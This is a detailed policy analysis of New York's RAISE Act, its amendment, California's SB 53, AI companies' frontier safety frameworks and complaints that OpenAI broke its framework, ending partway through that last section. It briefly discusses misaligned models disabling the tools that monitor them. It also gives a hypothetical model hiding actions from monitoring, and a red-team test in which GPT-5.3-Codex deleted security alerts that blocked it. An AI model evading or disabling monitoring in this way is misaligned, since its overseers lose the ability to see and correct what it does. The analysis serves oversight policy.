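State senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored the original bill, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). It applied to a "large developer", meaning one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for such models. The bill set no revenue test, so a start-up with few sales that met both conditions would have had the same duties as Google.

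The bill defined a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power. It also covered cheaper models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output, if the computing cost more than $5 million. This clause applied only to companies that had already passed the $100 million total, so a small company that distilled a rival's model for $6 million would have had no duties.

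The bill defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that committed a serious crime without meaningful human intervention. Unlike SB 53, the bill did not require a single incident, so a long series of automated thefts could have counted. A developer was responsible for harm caused by a person only if the developer's own activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented the harm.

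Before deploying a model, the developer had to put a written safety and security protocol into effect. The protocol had to:

- describe reasonable protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm;
- describe cybersecurity measures against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers;
- explain in detail how the developer would test whether the model posed an unreasonable risk, and whether modifying it or combining it with other software would increase the risk;
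- name senior staff responsible for compliance.

The words "appropriately reduce" set a standard that SB 53 lacks. If a company's protections were too weak to reduce the risk appropriately, its document did not qualify as a protocol, even if staff followed it faithfully.

The developer had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and, on request, show the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services a copy with only the redactions federal law required. It had to review the protocol every year in light of its models' capabilities and the industry's best practices. The developer also had to keep test records for as long as it deployed the model and for five years afterward, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests.

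The bill as passed did not require audits. The California committee staff who added an audit requirement to SB 53 had cited the bill as a precedent, but they may have been relying on an earlier version.

### The release ban and its likeness to SB 1047

Under one sentence of the bill, a large developer could not release a frontier model where the release "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A separate clause required "appropriate safeguards" to prevent such a risk.

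The enrolled version of SB 1047 had prohibited release on the same ground. Both bills also applied the ban to a developer's own use of its model, with exceptions for training, evaluation and legal compliance.

The definition of a safety incident was also close to SB 1047's. It covered critical harm itself, autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, the theft or escape of a model's weights, critical failures of controls, and unauthorised use of a model. The other events counted only if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The developer had to report an incident within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning facts that supported a reasonable belief that it had happened.

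The New York bill left out much of the rest of SB 1047. It imposed no duties before training and did not require a developer to be able to shut down a model, hire an auditor, or have an executive sign a statement of compliance. A developer had to form a view about the risk before release but did not have to disclose that view or its reasons. The bill also gave courts less guidance than SB 1047 on what was unreasonable, because it did not list the factors to consider.

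New York's attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. SB 1047 capped fines at 10 and 30 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. The two bills' limits would have been the same for a model trained with $100 million of computing power, but for one trained with $1 billion, SB 1047's would have risen to $100 million and $300 million. New York's attorney general could have sought a fine without waiting for harm or an imminent threat, whereas SB 1047's final version required one or the other. A court could also have ordered a developer to halt a release.

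Suppose a developer's tests showed that a new model could guide a novice through most of the work of making a dangerous virus, and that its filters blocked four out of five attempts to get this help. The June bill would have let the attorney general ask a court to stop the release, on the grounds that the attempts that got through posed an unreasonable risk. The final law requires the developer to summarise its assessments and their results when it releases the model, but allows the release unless the developer's own framework rules it out.

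The sponsors gave the ban little emphasis when presenting the bill. After the Senate vote, Gounardes (2025) compared the bill's safeguards to a car's seatbelts and airbags in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*. His office's list of the bill's requirements included published protocols, incident reports and penalties, but not the ban.

### Hochul's signature and the bargain

Hochul took nearly all the time she had to act on the bill, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Ha (2025) reports in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* that she proposed changes to scale it back after the technology industry lobbied. Bores accused "AI oligarchs" of last-ditch attempts to wipe out the bill, without naming any company.

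In her signing memorandum, Hochul gave a different reason for the changes: the bill lacked "adequate specificity". The complaint was partly fair, since the bill didn't explain words such as "unreasonable" and "appropriate". But legislators deleted the ban when they could have addressed the complaint by adding definitions or a list of factors, as California's legislators had done in SB 1047.

Hochul also argued for consistency between states. She said in the signing announcement, *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety* (EIN Presswire), that building on California's law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". She signed the bill on 19 December 2025, a week after President Trump's order against state AI laws (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025).

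Both sponsors defended the bargain in the same announcement. Gounardes called it "an enormous win". Bores said New York now had "the strongest AI transparency law in the country", one that went beyond SB 53 and prepared the way for further legislation. Neither mentioned the loss of the release ban. Bores's claim is easier to defend because it concerns transparency, not a standard of safety. The sponsors may have thought the alternative was a veto like the one that left California without a law in 2024.

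Hochul signed the June bill unchanged in December, including its ban on unsafe releases. Legislators introduced the amending bill on 6 January, and it passed the second chamber on 11 March, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

The original law was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after Governor Hochul signed it. On 27 March, she signed the amendment that postponed it. Read literally, the original law, including its release ban, was therefore in force for eight days.

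### What New York took from California

The New York State Legislature repealed the original article and replaced it with one that repeats much of SB 53 almost word for word. The new article adopts California's $500 million revenue test and its definitions, including the four kinds of critical safety incident. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports, so a developer can publish one set of documents for both states.

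| Provision | New York bill, June 2025 | Final New York law | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on release at an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Standard for the developer's plan | Must "appropriately reduce" the risk | None | None |
| State's right to see the plan without the developer's own redactions | Yes | None stated | None stated |
| Test records that outsiders could use to repeat the tests | Required | Not required | Not required |
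| Theft of weights that injures nobody | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Not reportable on that ground | Not reportable on that ground |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum fine per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| Court orders against violations | Yes | Only under other laws | Only under other laws |
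| Special whistleblower protections | No | No | Yes |
| Registration with the state | No | Yes | No |

The final law is stricter than the June bill in a few respects. A large developer must now have a published framework as soon as it starts training a frontier model, whether or not it plans to release it. IAPP points out that developers no longer have to publish their safety plans before releasing a model, but this change matters less than it seems because of the new rule on training. The final law also adds SB 53's requirements for transparency reports and confidential summaries of risks from in-house use.

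The rule on false statements is broader too. The June bill only prohibited developers from knowingly making false or misleading statements about their required documents. The final law adopts SB 53's rule, which applies regardless of what the developer knew and is not limited to those documents.

New York legislators did not copy SB 53's whistleblower rules, so an employee there who learns that a company has skipped a promised test must rely on other laws for protection.

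### Where New York's law goes further than SB 53

New York gives companies three days to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 in California, and the reporting period can start earlier. Suppose an engineer finds on Monday that a model has hidden some of its actions from the company's monitoring software, and an investigation confirms on Friday that this was a critical safety incident. If Monday's evidence was enough for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, the company must report it to New York by Thursday. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only on Friday and has 15 days from then to report it.

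The earlier start makes it harder for a company to delay a report by prolonging its investigation.

New York also adopted California's 24-hour alert for incidents that pose an imminent danger. This alert does not replace the 72-hour report, according to the new state office's website, as cited in Infobae's news report *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

That office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is part of the Department of Financial Services. It has more control than Cal OES over the confidential summaries of risks from in-house use. A developer in California can choose any reasonable schedule for submitting them as long as it informs the state, but in New York DIGIT must agree to any schedule other than a quarterly one. DIGIT may pass the summaries to other government bodies, and it must consider sending them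 to the attorney general, who has the power to sue.

New York also continues to receive incident reports if a developer follows an equivalent federal rule instead of the state's, because the developer must send DIGIT a copy of each federal report when filing it.

The final law still forbids deployment in one situation. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of DIGIT's costs. The statement must give the company's names, addresses and three contacts. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it or did in the previous five years. If the company or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, it must list only owners of 50 per cent or more. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the facts change.

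This works more as a register than a licence, since the law does not provide for DIGIT to refuse a statement because a model is dangerous. A developer that fails to file or to correct false information faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. Over a year, that would be $365,000, or about 0.07 per cent of the revenue of a company at the $500 million threshold.

The attorney general can seek much larger penalties for the same four failures that California penalizes. These penalties are a tenth of those in the June bill, but the higher limit for repeat violations gives New York slightly more leverage than California has over a company that keeps breaking its commitments.

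DIGIT must also report to the governor and legislative leaders every year from 2028. The report must include anonymised information about incidents, anything else DIGIT considers relevant to frontier model safety, and any changes to the law that DIGIT recommends.

### Whether the office can demand proof that a framework is adequate

*Rulemaking authority* (New York State Legislature, 2026), a short section of the law, authorises DIGIT to adopt rules that implement the act. DIGIT also "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" where it determines that these would help safety and transparency. The section gives three examples: providing information after a critical safety incident, sharing plans and protocols, and sending frameworks to DIGIT. Without a new rule, a developer does not have to send DIGIT its framework, and staff would have to read the redacted version on the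 company's website.

There is a good argument that DIGIT could require evidence of adequacy. The list of examples is not exhaustive, and every framework must already describe in detail how the developer reviews the adequacy of its safeguards when deciding to deploy a model. A rule could require the developer to report the review's conclusions and the reasons for them. This would still be a reporting requirement, but it would produce something close to a safety case. The clause would be pointless if DIGIT could only "consider" such requirements and not impose them, as a developer might argue, especially since the sentence before it allows DIGIT to adopt rules.

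A minimum safety standard would be harder to justify under the same section. The extra requirements the section mentions all concern information, whereas a rule that frameworks must provide a certain level of protection would regulate conduct. Developers would also argue that the legislature had enacted a release ban and then repealed it, so DIGIT could not restore the ban by regulation.

The law also does not specify what happens if a developer's evidence is unconvincing. DIGIT cannot reject a framework or block a model's release. It could recommend a change in the law or refer the matter to the attorney general, who could sue only over a violation. A weak framework is not a violation if it addresses all ten required subjects and the developer follows it.

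DIGIT could take a more aggressive route through the disclosure statement. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and a large developer cannot lawfully operate in New York without one. Read literally, this would let DIGIT demand evidence of adequacy in the statement. A court would probably reject this reading, because everything else in that section concerns a company's identity, owners, contacts and fees.

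In the statute, assessing developers means charging each of them a share of the department's costs. The statute does not direct DIGIT to evaluate how safe the developers are. The governor's announcement in December 2025 that the office would "assess large frontier developers" gave the impression of a stronger office.

Gounardes has since tried to give DIGIT a clearer mandate. On 15 May 2026 he introduced *An act to amend the general business law* (New York State Legislature, 2026), which would require DIGIT to adopt regulations by 1 July 2028 setting minimum standards for large developers' frameworks. He may have thought DIGIT's existing power was too narrow for this, or he may have wanted to make sure DIGIT used it. The bill would restore the principle that a developer's plan must meet an outside standard, which the legislature had given up in the amendment two months earlier.

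### Preparations for January 2027

Hochul announced DIGIT in her State of the State address in January 2026. On 21 September she named Marc Gilman its deputy director for the RAISE Act. He was the office's first full-time hire, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, although staff from the Department of Financial Services were already working on the law and more hires were to follow. Gilman had been general counsel and head of compliance at Theta Lake, which sells compliance and security software for AI. Finance.ua's Ukrainian news article *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports that the state budgeted $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to implement the act, but officials had not said how large the office would be.

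DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January to register. A state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against companies that did not register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

On the day the portal opened, Hochul launched a research centre at Binghamton University with $55 million in donations and capital. The centre will test advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. This could give the state expert opinions on whether the frameworks are adequate, but the RAISE Act does not require developers to give the centre access to their models or to act on its findings.

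On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce AI laws (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Her office will need its own expertise, because only the attorney general can seek penalties when a developer breaks its framework or fails to report an incident.

DIGIT does not appear to have proposed any regulations by late November. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide from that time, mentions only the department's guidance, which requires developers to file their summaries of in-house risks within 30 days of the end of each quarter. If the first reporting period is the first quarter of 2027, the first summaries will be due by 30 April.

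Hochul has said she is looking for ways to build on the act. In September she raised one possibility, a compulsory "kill switch" for AI systems (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but no version of the RAISE Act has required this.

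## The first frameworks and reports published under SB 53

Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a new document to satisfy SB 53 and kept their older safety policies as voluntary ones. Other large developers seem to have relied on policies they already had. Both new documents leave the company to judge how much risk is acceptable and only partly cover models used inside the company.

### What the companies published

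Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, 13 days before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail its compliance plans, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, almost five months after the law took effect. Its older Preparedness Framework was already public.

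The table lists these documents and those of five other companies. Most of the dates come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on safety. The entries for Microsoft and Amazon come from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' policies. METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The date for Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes from the policy itself.

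| Company | Document | Version | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | March 2026 | New, for SB 53 and other laws |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 8 July 2026 | Voluntary policy since 2023 |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | New, for California and the EU |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 15 April 2025 | Older company policy |
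| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 17 April 2026 | Company policy since May 2024 |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 7 April 2026 | Follows its Frontier AI Framework of 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | 20 August 2025 | Older company policy |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | In place by December 2025 | Older company policy |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | In place by December 2025 | Older company policy |

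An older policy can meet SB 53's requirement if it covers the ten subjects in the law. Google DeepMind had such a policy well before the law. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced its third version a week before Newsom signed SB 53, and the company revised it the following April. The Future of Life Institute lists no separate legal document for Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. This doesn't prove that none exist, because the institute also left out OpenAI's new framework, which was published six days before the institute stopped collecting evidence.

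Anthropic published early and had been treating itself as subject to the law for months by May 2026, when CSIS estimated that none of its models exceeded the compute threshold.

### Enforceable and voluntary promises

Anthropic calls the new document its "compliance framework for SB 53" and the Responsible Scaling Policy its "voluntary safety policy". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly describes itself as the company's framework under the California law. OpenAI uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Its legal department oversees changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

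SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework, so Anthropic probably would not violate that clause if it skipped an outside review that it had promised only in its voluntary policy. It could also change the voluntary policy without publishing the justification that SB 53 requires for changes to a framework. But if it falsely claimed to have carried out the review, it could still break the law's rule against misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

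OpenAI's two documents are harder to separate. OpenAI writes that they "together describe" its practices and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how it decides on deployment. The attorney general could argue that this reference makes the appendix part of the legal framework. OpenAI could reply that it named only one document as its framework under SB 53. Whether the appendix counts affects how much of OpenAI's conduct the state can police, and critics have already accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments.

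The companies have reasons for the split besides limiting their liability, since a single document would have had to reconcile different definitions. Anthropic's voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" for the most extreme dangers, such as threats to human existence, while SB 53's definition sets a much lower threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not depend on a legal compute threshold, and OpenAI also uses its new framework as the public summary of the safety plan that the EU's code of practice requires.

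### Thresholds for catastrophic risk

Anthropic and OpenAI both use SB 53's harm thresholds of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Neither mentions serious injuries alongside the figure of 50, although SB 53 counts them equally with deaths. The omission may not matter much, because both companies present the figures as examples of severe harm. OpenAI also writes that it uses the law's definition.

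xAI set a higher bar in its August 2025 policy. It counted malicious use as catastrophic if it posed a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. An attack that killed 70 people and did little other damage would exceed SB 53's threshold but not xAI's. Google DeepMind gives no figures and distinguishes only between "severe" harm and "significant" harm.

These companies choose safeguards based on what a model can do. OpenAI has three capability tiers each for cyberattacks, for loss of control, and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches the middle weapons tier if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches the top tier if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to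 finish without human help.

OpenAI took these two descriptions almost word for word from the "High" and "Critical" thresholds in its older Preparedness Framework, which METR quotes. In that framework, OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if the economic damage ran to hundreds of billions of dollars. It has since lowered the harm in its definition from thousands of casualties to about 50, but has not lowered the capability that triggers extra safeguards. A model that made a trained chemist somewhat faster at producing a known poison might therefore raise the risk of an attack that killed 60 people while remaining in OpenAI's lowest tier.

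The other companies also describe most of their thresholds in words:

- Anthropic has two tiers for each of four risks. For cyberattacks, a model passes from giving meaningful assistance to carrying out complete operations by itself.
- Google DeepMind has "critical capability levels" for severe harm and, since April 2026, lower "tracked capability levels" for significant harm. It also sets alert thresholds, which warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next assessment.
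- Meta sorts models into moderate, high and critical risk. It uses benchmark scores for cyberattacks but discloses no specific scores or tests for chemical and biological weapons.
- Microsoft uses four levels, from low to critical, and defends wording over numbers as more flexible while the science is young.
- Amazon has critical thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

xAI relies more on numbers, with benchmark scores for biological and chemical misuse and for loss of control. A score is easier to check than a phrase such as "meaningful help". It is only useful, though, if someone has shown what it implies about a real attack and what the company must do after a model crosses it. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI did neither.

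OpenAI calls its thresholds for cyberattacks "measurable" but describes them with phrases such as "substantial capability uplift" and "reasonably hardened targets". Before a release, it runs tests with cutoff scores, set in advance, that indicate whether a model may have reached a new tier. It does not publish those cutoffs in the framework, so an outsider cannot tell how close a model came to the next tier.

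### Conditions for releasing a model

OpenAI's firmest promise is not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels" unless it adds safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. This promise resembles the release bans in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, and SB 53 makes it enforceable. But OpenAI decides what risk is acceptable, whereas under those bills a court could have decided what risk was unreasonable.

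Anthropic judges whether a risk is acceptable by the scale and probability of harm, and reviews its risk tiers with "appropriate safety margins". OpenAI uses nearly the same words. Both probably drew on the EU's code of practice, which calls for companies to set risk tiers and safety margins. The code also calls for measurable thresholds of acceptable risk, but the California documents follow its vocabulary more closely than they follow that provision.

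OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold "out of an abundance of caution", when it had no direct evidence of this but could not rule it out. SB 1047's first draft similarly required developers to add safeguards if they could not rule out a dangerous capability. OpenAI does not promise to take this approach every time.

When a Google DeepMind model reaches a critical capability level, staff develop safeguards, test how well they withstand attack, and prepare a safety case. An internal governance body reviews this work before release. The company can update the safety case later if monitoring reveals new problems.

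METR and the Future of Life Institute reached different but compatible findings about xAI because they assessed different things. METR checked whether companies' policies contained conditions for halting deployment, and counted xAI among nine whose policies did. The institute's reviewers judged whether such a condition would constrain the company. They found that no procedure connected xAI's thresholds to its decisions, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

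A condition's effect also depends on who applies it. OpenAI's leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews a model's risks and safeguards. The institute could not determine which body at Google DeepMind can stop a release without the executives' agreement, and it found that Meta's board has no power over deployment decisions.

### Models used inside the company

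OpenAI's framework covers in-house use more narrowly than SB 53 does. Its assessments and safeguards apply to released models and, "in some cases internally," to risks from models that circumvent oversight.

Suppose employees are using an unreleased model that never tries to evade its monitors but could help a malicious insider design a pathogen. SB 53 counts this as a risk from internal use, but OpenAI's scope clause, on its face, leaves it out. The attorney general could therefore argue that the framework omits part of a required subject. OpenAI could point to other passages where it says it may assess a model during development and approve it for internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable.

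OpenAI's older policy, the Preparedness Framework, is stricter on this point. It requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" threshold, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI did not repeat that rule in the new framework.

Anthropic's legal framework has a similar gap, since it applies mainly to models that outsiders can use. Some internal uses "may also be subject" to its processes, while others come under separate processes that Anthropic was still developing. Google DeepMind applies its safeguards against misuse only to external releases, but its safeguards against misaligned models and automated AI research also cover high-risk internal deployments. Meta considers plans for internal deployment when it assesses a model, and its critical tier covers dangers from continued development itself.

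Outside testing rarely covers the period of internal use. OpenAI was the only company to tell the Future of Life Institute how its external evaluations related to internal use. It said that outside testers finished only after "some period of broad internal use".

### Outside evaluation

OpenAI writes that it "may solicit" help from outside experts to assess risks or judge safeguards. This could include independent tests of a model near a new tier, or an expert opinion on a planned release. Because outside help is optional, OpenAI could release a model without any outside evaluation and still comply with its framework.

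Anthropic makes stronger promises in its voluntary policy. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its systems and its reasons for continuing to develop and deploy them. Anthropic describes these reports as "subject to review by independent external parties". The policy also provides for outsiders to check whether the company followed its own procedures. Because these promises are in the voluntary policy, SB 53's penalty for breaking a framework probably does not apply to them.

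Both companies already use outside testers. Anthropic names the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and METR among its partners. But the institute's reviewers distinguished between giving outsiders access to a model and letting them audit the company's own assessments, and they found almost no independent audits of those assessments. One noted that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". They also questioned the independence of testers whom OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay.

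Google DeepMind had no internal or external audit mechanism. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the April revision overall but called its new governance section "thin" and criticised the company for continuing to rely on its own judgement. Meta invites outside experts to workshops on possible threats, which helps it decide what to test but does not verify the results. xAI worked with the biosecurity group SecureBio on a set of test questions but named no auditor.

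### Arguments and descriptions of process

Although SB 53 asks only for a description of process, some companies also promise an argument that a model is safe.

Google DeepMind comes closest to promising a safety case by name, but only once a model has reached a critical capability level. Anthropic's legal framework requires a safety argument for each capability threshold, explaining why a model with that capability is safe enough. OpenAI promises to "document a justification" for treating a model's risks as acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification "may no longer hold". Listing those conditions is valuable because staff then know in advance what evidence should change their minds.

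None of this guarantees that the public will see the justification. OpenAI promises to document its justification and, separately, to publish details of its assessments. It could keep both promises by publishing test results and withholding the reasoning that connects them to the decision.

Anthropic goes further in its Risk Reports, publishing its overall judgement of the risk and the reasons for it. In its voluntary policy, it recommends that all developers make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing their models. The commitments it makes for itself alone are less ambitious. For weapons that are already known, for example, it promises to maintain or improve its current protections.

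At the other end, xAI lists measures such as safety training and filters without explaining when it would strengthen them or why they are enough. Meta plans to develop safety cases for loss of control before its models become capable enough to need them. For chemical and biological weapons, it describes types of tests and safeguards but gives readers little basis for judging whether they are enough.

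### The reports that accompany new models

OpenAI records its results in a "Safety and Security Model Report", which it equates with the transparency report that SB 53 requires. It also publishes details in system cards "or in other reporting" when it launches a model. Anthropic publishes a system card or an addendum with each new family of models.

Both companies describe their reports as including the risk assessments and results that SB 53 requires. OpenAI also promises to record its safeguards, which covers part of the required account of how it followed its framework. Neither description mentions the extent to which outside evaluators took part, which SB 53 also requires. The reports may still include this, but it is worth checking, because the institute found that companies disclosed little about how independent their testers were.

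In its framework, OpenAI promises to revise its report on a model subject to the EU's AI Act if it has reason to think that its grounds for accepting the model's risks no longer hold. This could happen if, for instance, someone discovered a month after release that a simple trick defeats the model's filters. The framework contains no equivalent promise under California law, and SB 53 does not require one. Californians may still benefit from the European rule if OpenAI publishes the revised report.

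The same pattern appears in OpenAI's yearly review of the framework. OpenAI promises a plan to correct any departure from the EU code that the review finds, but makes no such promise about departures from SB 53.

Many reports also omit important information. According to the Future of Life Institute, no company had run controlled trials with people to measure how much its current flagship model would help someone cause harm. xAI reported no data on its models' ability to automate AI research. These omissions do not necessarily violate the law, since a company may not have promised these tests in its framework.

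### What independent reviewers found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) provides a baseline from the month before the law took effect. It scored every company below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The companies used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and most qualified significant actions with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". Their plans for loss of control were especially weak and often only listed open research questions.

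The Future of Life Institute's index is broader. The institute collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June 2026, from public documents and a survey that five of them answered. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators, and seven experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the grades and set no fixed weights for the indicators. The grades for safety frameworks were:

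- Anthropic, B−
- OpenAI, C+
- Google DeepMind, C
- Meta, C−
- xAI, D
- Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, D−
- DeepSeek and Mistral, F

The last four companies had published no framework. Reviewers rated Anthropic's framework the most detailed and praised its definitions, risk tiers and naming of a responsible officer. They criticized companies across the industry for having few numerical thresholds, little independent oversight, and no clear authority to stop a release.

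Neither the index nor the earlier study measures compliance with SB 53. The institute gave its experts the relevant parts of the law as background and told them not to use those parts as a grading rubric. A company could therefore earn a D while complying fully, or a B despite breaking a specific promise. OpenAI's grade is based on its Preparedness Framework, not on the document it wrote to comply with SB 53.

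There is also reason to be cautious about the letter grades, which are seven experts' judgements of quality. The institute could not verify what companies reported about themselves and had to assume that official reports were true. It had also supported SB 1047, and one of the experts, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, a sponsor of SB 53. However, the institute selected its experts for having no conflicts of interest, and they were not lenient towards the practices the law has produced.

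Checking compliance requires comparing each promise in a framework with what the company did. METR's comparison covers only the promises. Of the twelve policies METR examined, nine contained conditions for halting deployment and eight contained conditions for halting development. Amazon and xAI were among the companies without conditions for halting development. Outsiders need internal records to determine whether any company honoured its conditions.

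### Whether enforceable promises lead companies to promise less

Companies may promise less if they fear penalties for breaking their commitments, and several did weaken theirs around the time SB 53 took effect. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

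Anthropic's case is the clearest, but it fits the theory badly. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced a commitment to pause unilaterally with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what competitors did. Anthropic had classed the policy as voluntary two months earlier, so SB 53's penalty for breaking a framework gave it little reason to weaken the pledge.

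Competition explains the change better. Under the new policy, Anthropic may justify a release partly by comparing its models' capabilities and safeguards with those of its rivals. If that comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, must approve the decision. Anthropic gives a more general reason on its website, saying it updated the policy to reflect its "current understanding" of AI and of how to reduce catastrophic risk.

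The episode also qualifies Anthropic's December claim that SB 53 ensures that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" as models improve or competition intensifies. Anthropic retreated openly, publishing the new version with a changelog, but no provision of SB 53 clearly required it to do so, because the pledge was outside its legal framework.

OpenAI's competitor clause dates from its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, when SB 53 was still a bill with no disclosure duties. The clause allowed OpenAI to adjust its safeguards in response to riskier releases by other companies, provided that it acknowledged the change publicly, did not increase the overall risk of severe harm and remained more protective than those companies. OpenAI left the clause out of its new, enforceable framework, which is therefore stricter on this point than the voluntary one. However, the new framework does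 not define "acceptable", which leaves room for the same comparison with competitors.

Changes at Google DeepMind and Meta offer better support for the theory. In December 2025 METR still found conditions for halting development in both companies' policies. Meta had written that it would "stop development" if a model reached the critical level and it could not reduce the danger. Both companies issued new versions in April 2026, and by July the institute's reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its pause commitments and that Meta had retreated from its own. If these policies are also the companies' legal frameworks, the companies weakened their promises just as the promises became enforceable. But competition also gave them a reason to do so, and a company has little reason to admit that the risk of a fine led it to weaken a promise.

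The new versions also add promises. Google DeepMind added its lower capability levels and raised its security standard against theft to cover insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. Meta added loss of control as a risk category and described its threat analysis in more detail.

Legal duties seem to have widened the range of risks that companies address. Anthropic's legally required framework includes cyberattacks, although its voluntary policy sets no threshold for them. By March 2026 Anthropic had added harmful manipulation, such as large-scale influence campaigns, and OpenAI also covers this risk. The EU's code includes it, but SB 53 does not. Both companies describe their methods for this risk as exploratory, so the added commitment is modest.

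SB 53 is not the main cause of vague wording either, because phrases such as "may consider" were common in the policies that companies wrote voluntarily. The law has more clearly affected where companies put their promises. Anthropic's commitment to outside review and OpenAI's rule on safeguards during development are both in documents the state probably cannot enforce. California could change that by requiring both commitments in every framework published under SB 53.

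## Two complaints that OpenAI did not follow its framework: GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra

In 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, twice accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. In February it alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards it had promised for models as good at hacking as GPT-5.3-Codex. In September it alleged that OpenAI had not published promised risk assessments for three releases, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said both times that it had complied with the law.

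Neither complaint depends on whether the models were safe, only on whether OpenAI kept the promises in its framework.

### The safeguards promised for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software, in early February. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first launch the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI was not certain that the model deserved the rating but could not rule it out, because the model had passed the cutoffs on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. In one test, set in simulated networks, the model completed 80 per cent of the scenarios, compared with about 53 per cent for the previous Codex model.

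The rating triggered requirements in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" of models rated High in cybersecurity. A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by hiding its abilities or sabotaging research. If such a model is also good at hacking and staff use it throughout the company, it might disable the tools that monitor it.

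One of OpenAI's tests, a simulated break-in, illustrates this skill. GPT-5.3-Codex set off security alerts that stopped it from finishing. It then found a key in a log file, used the key to enter the system that held the alerts, and deleted them. The testers had told it to attack the network, so the episode demonstrates ability but is weak evidence of misalignment.

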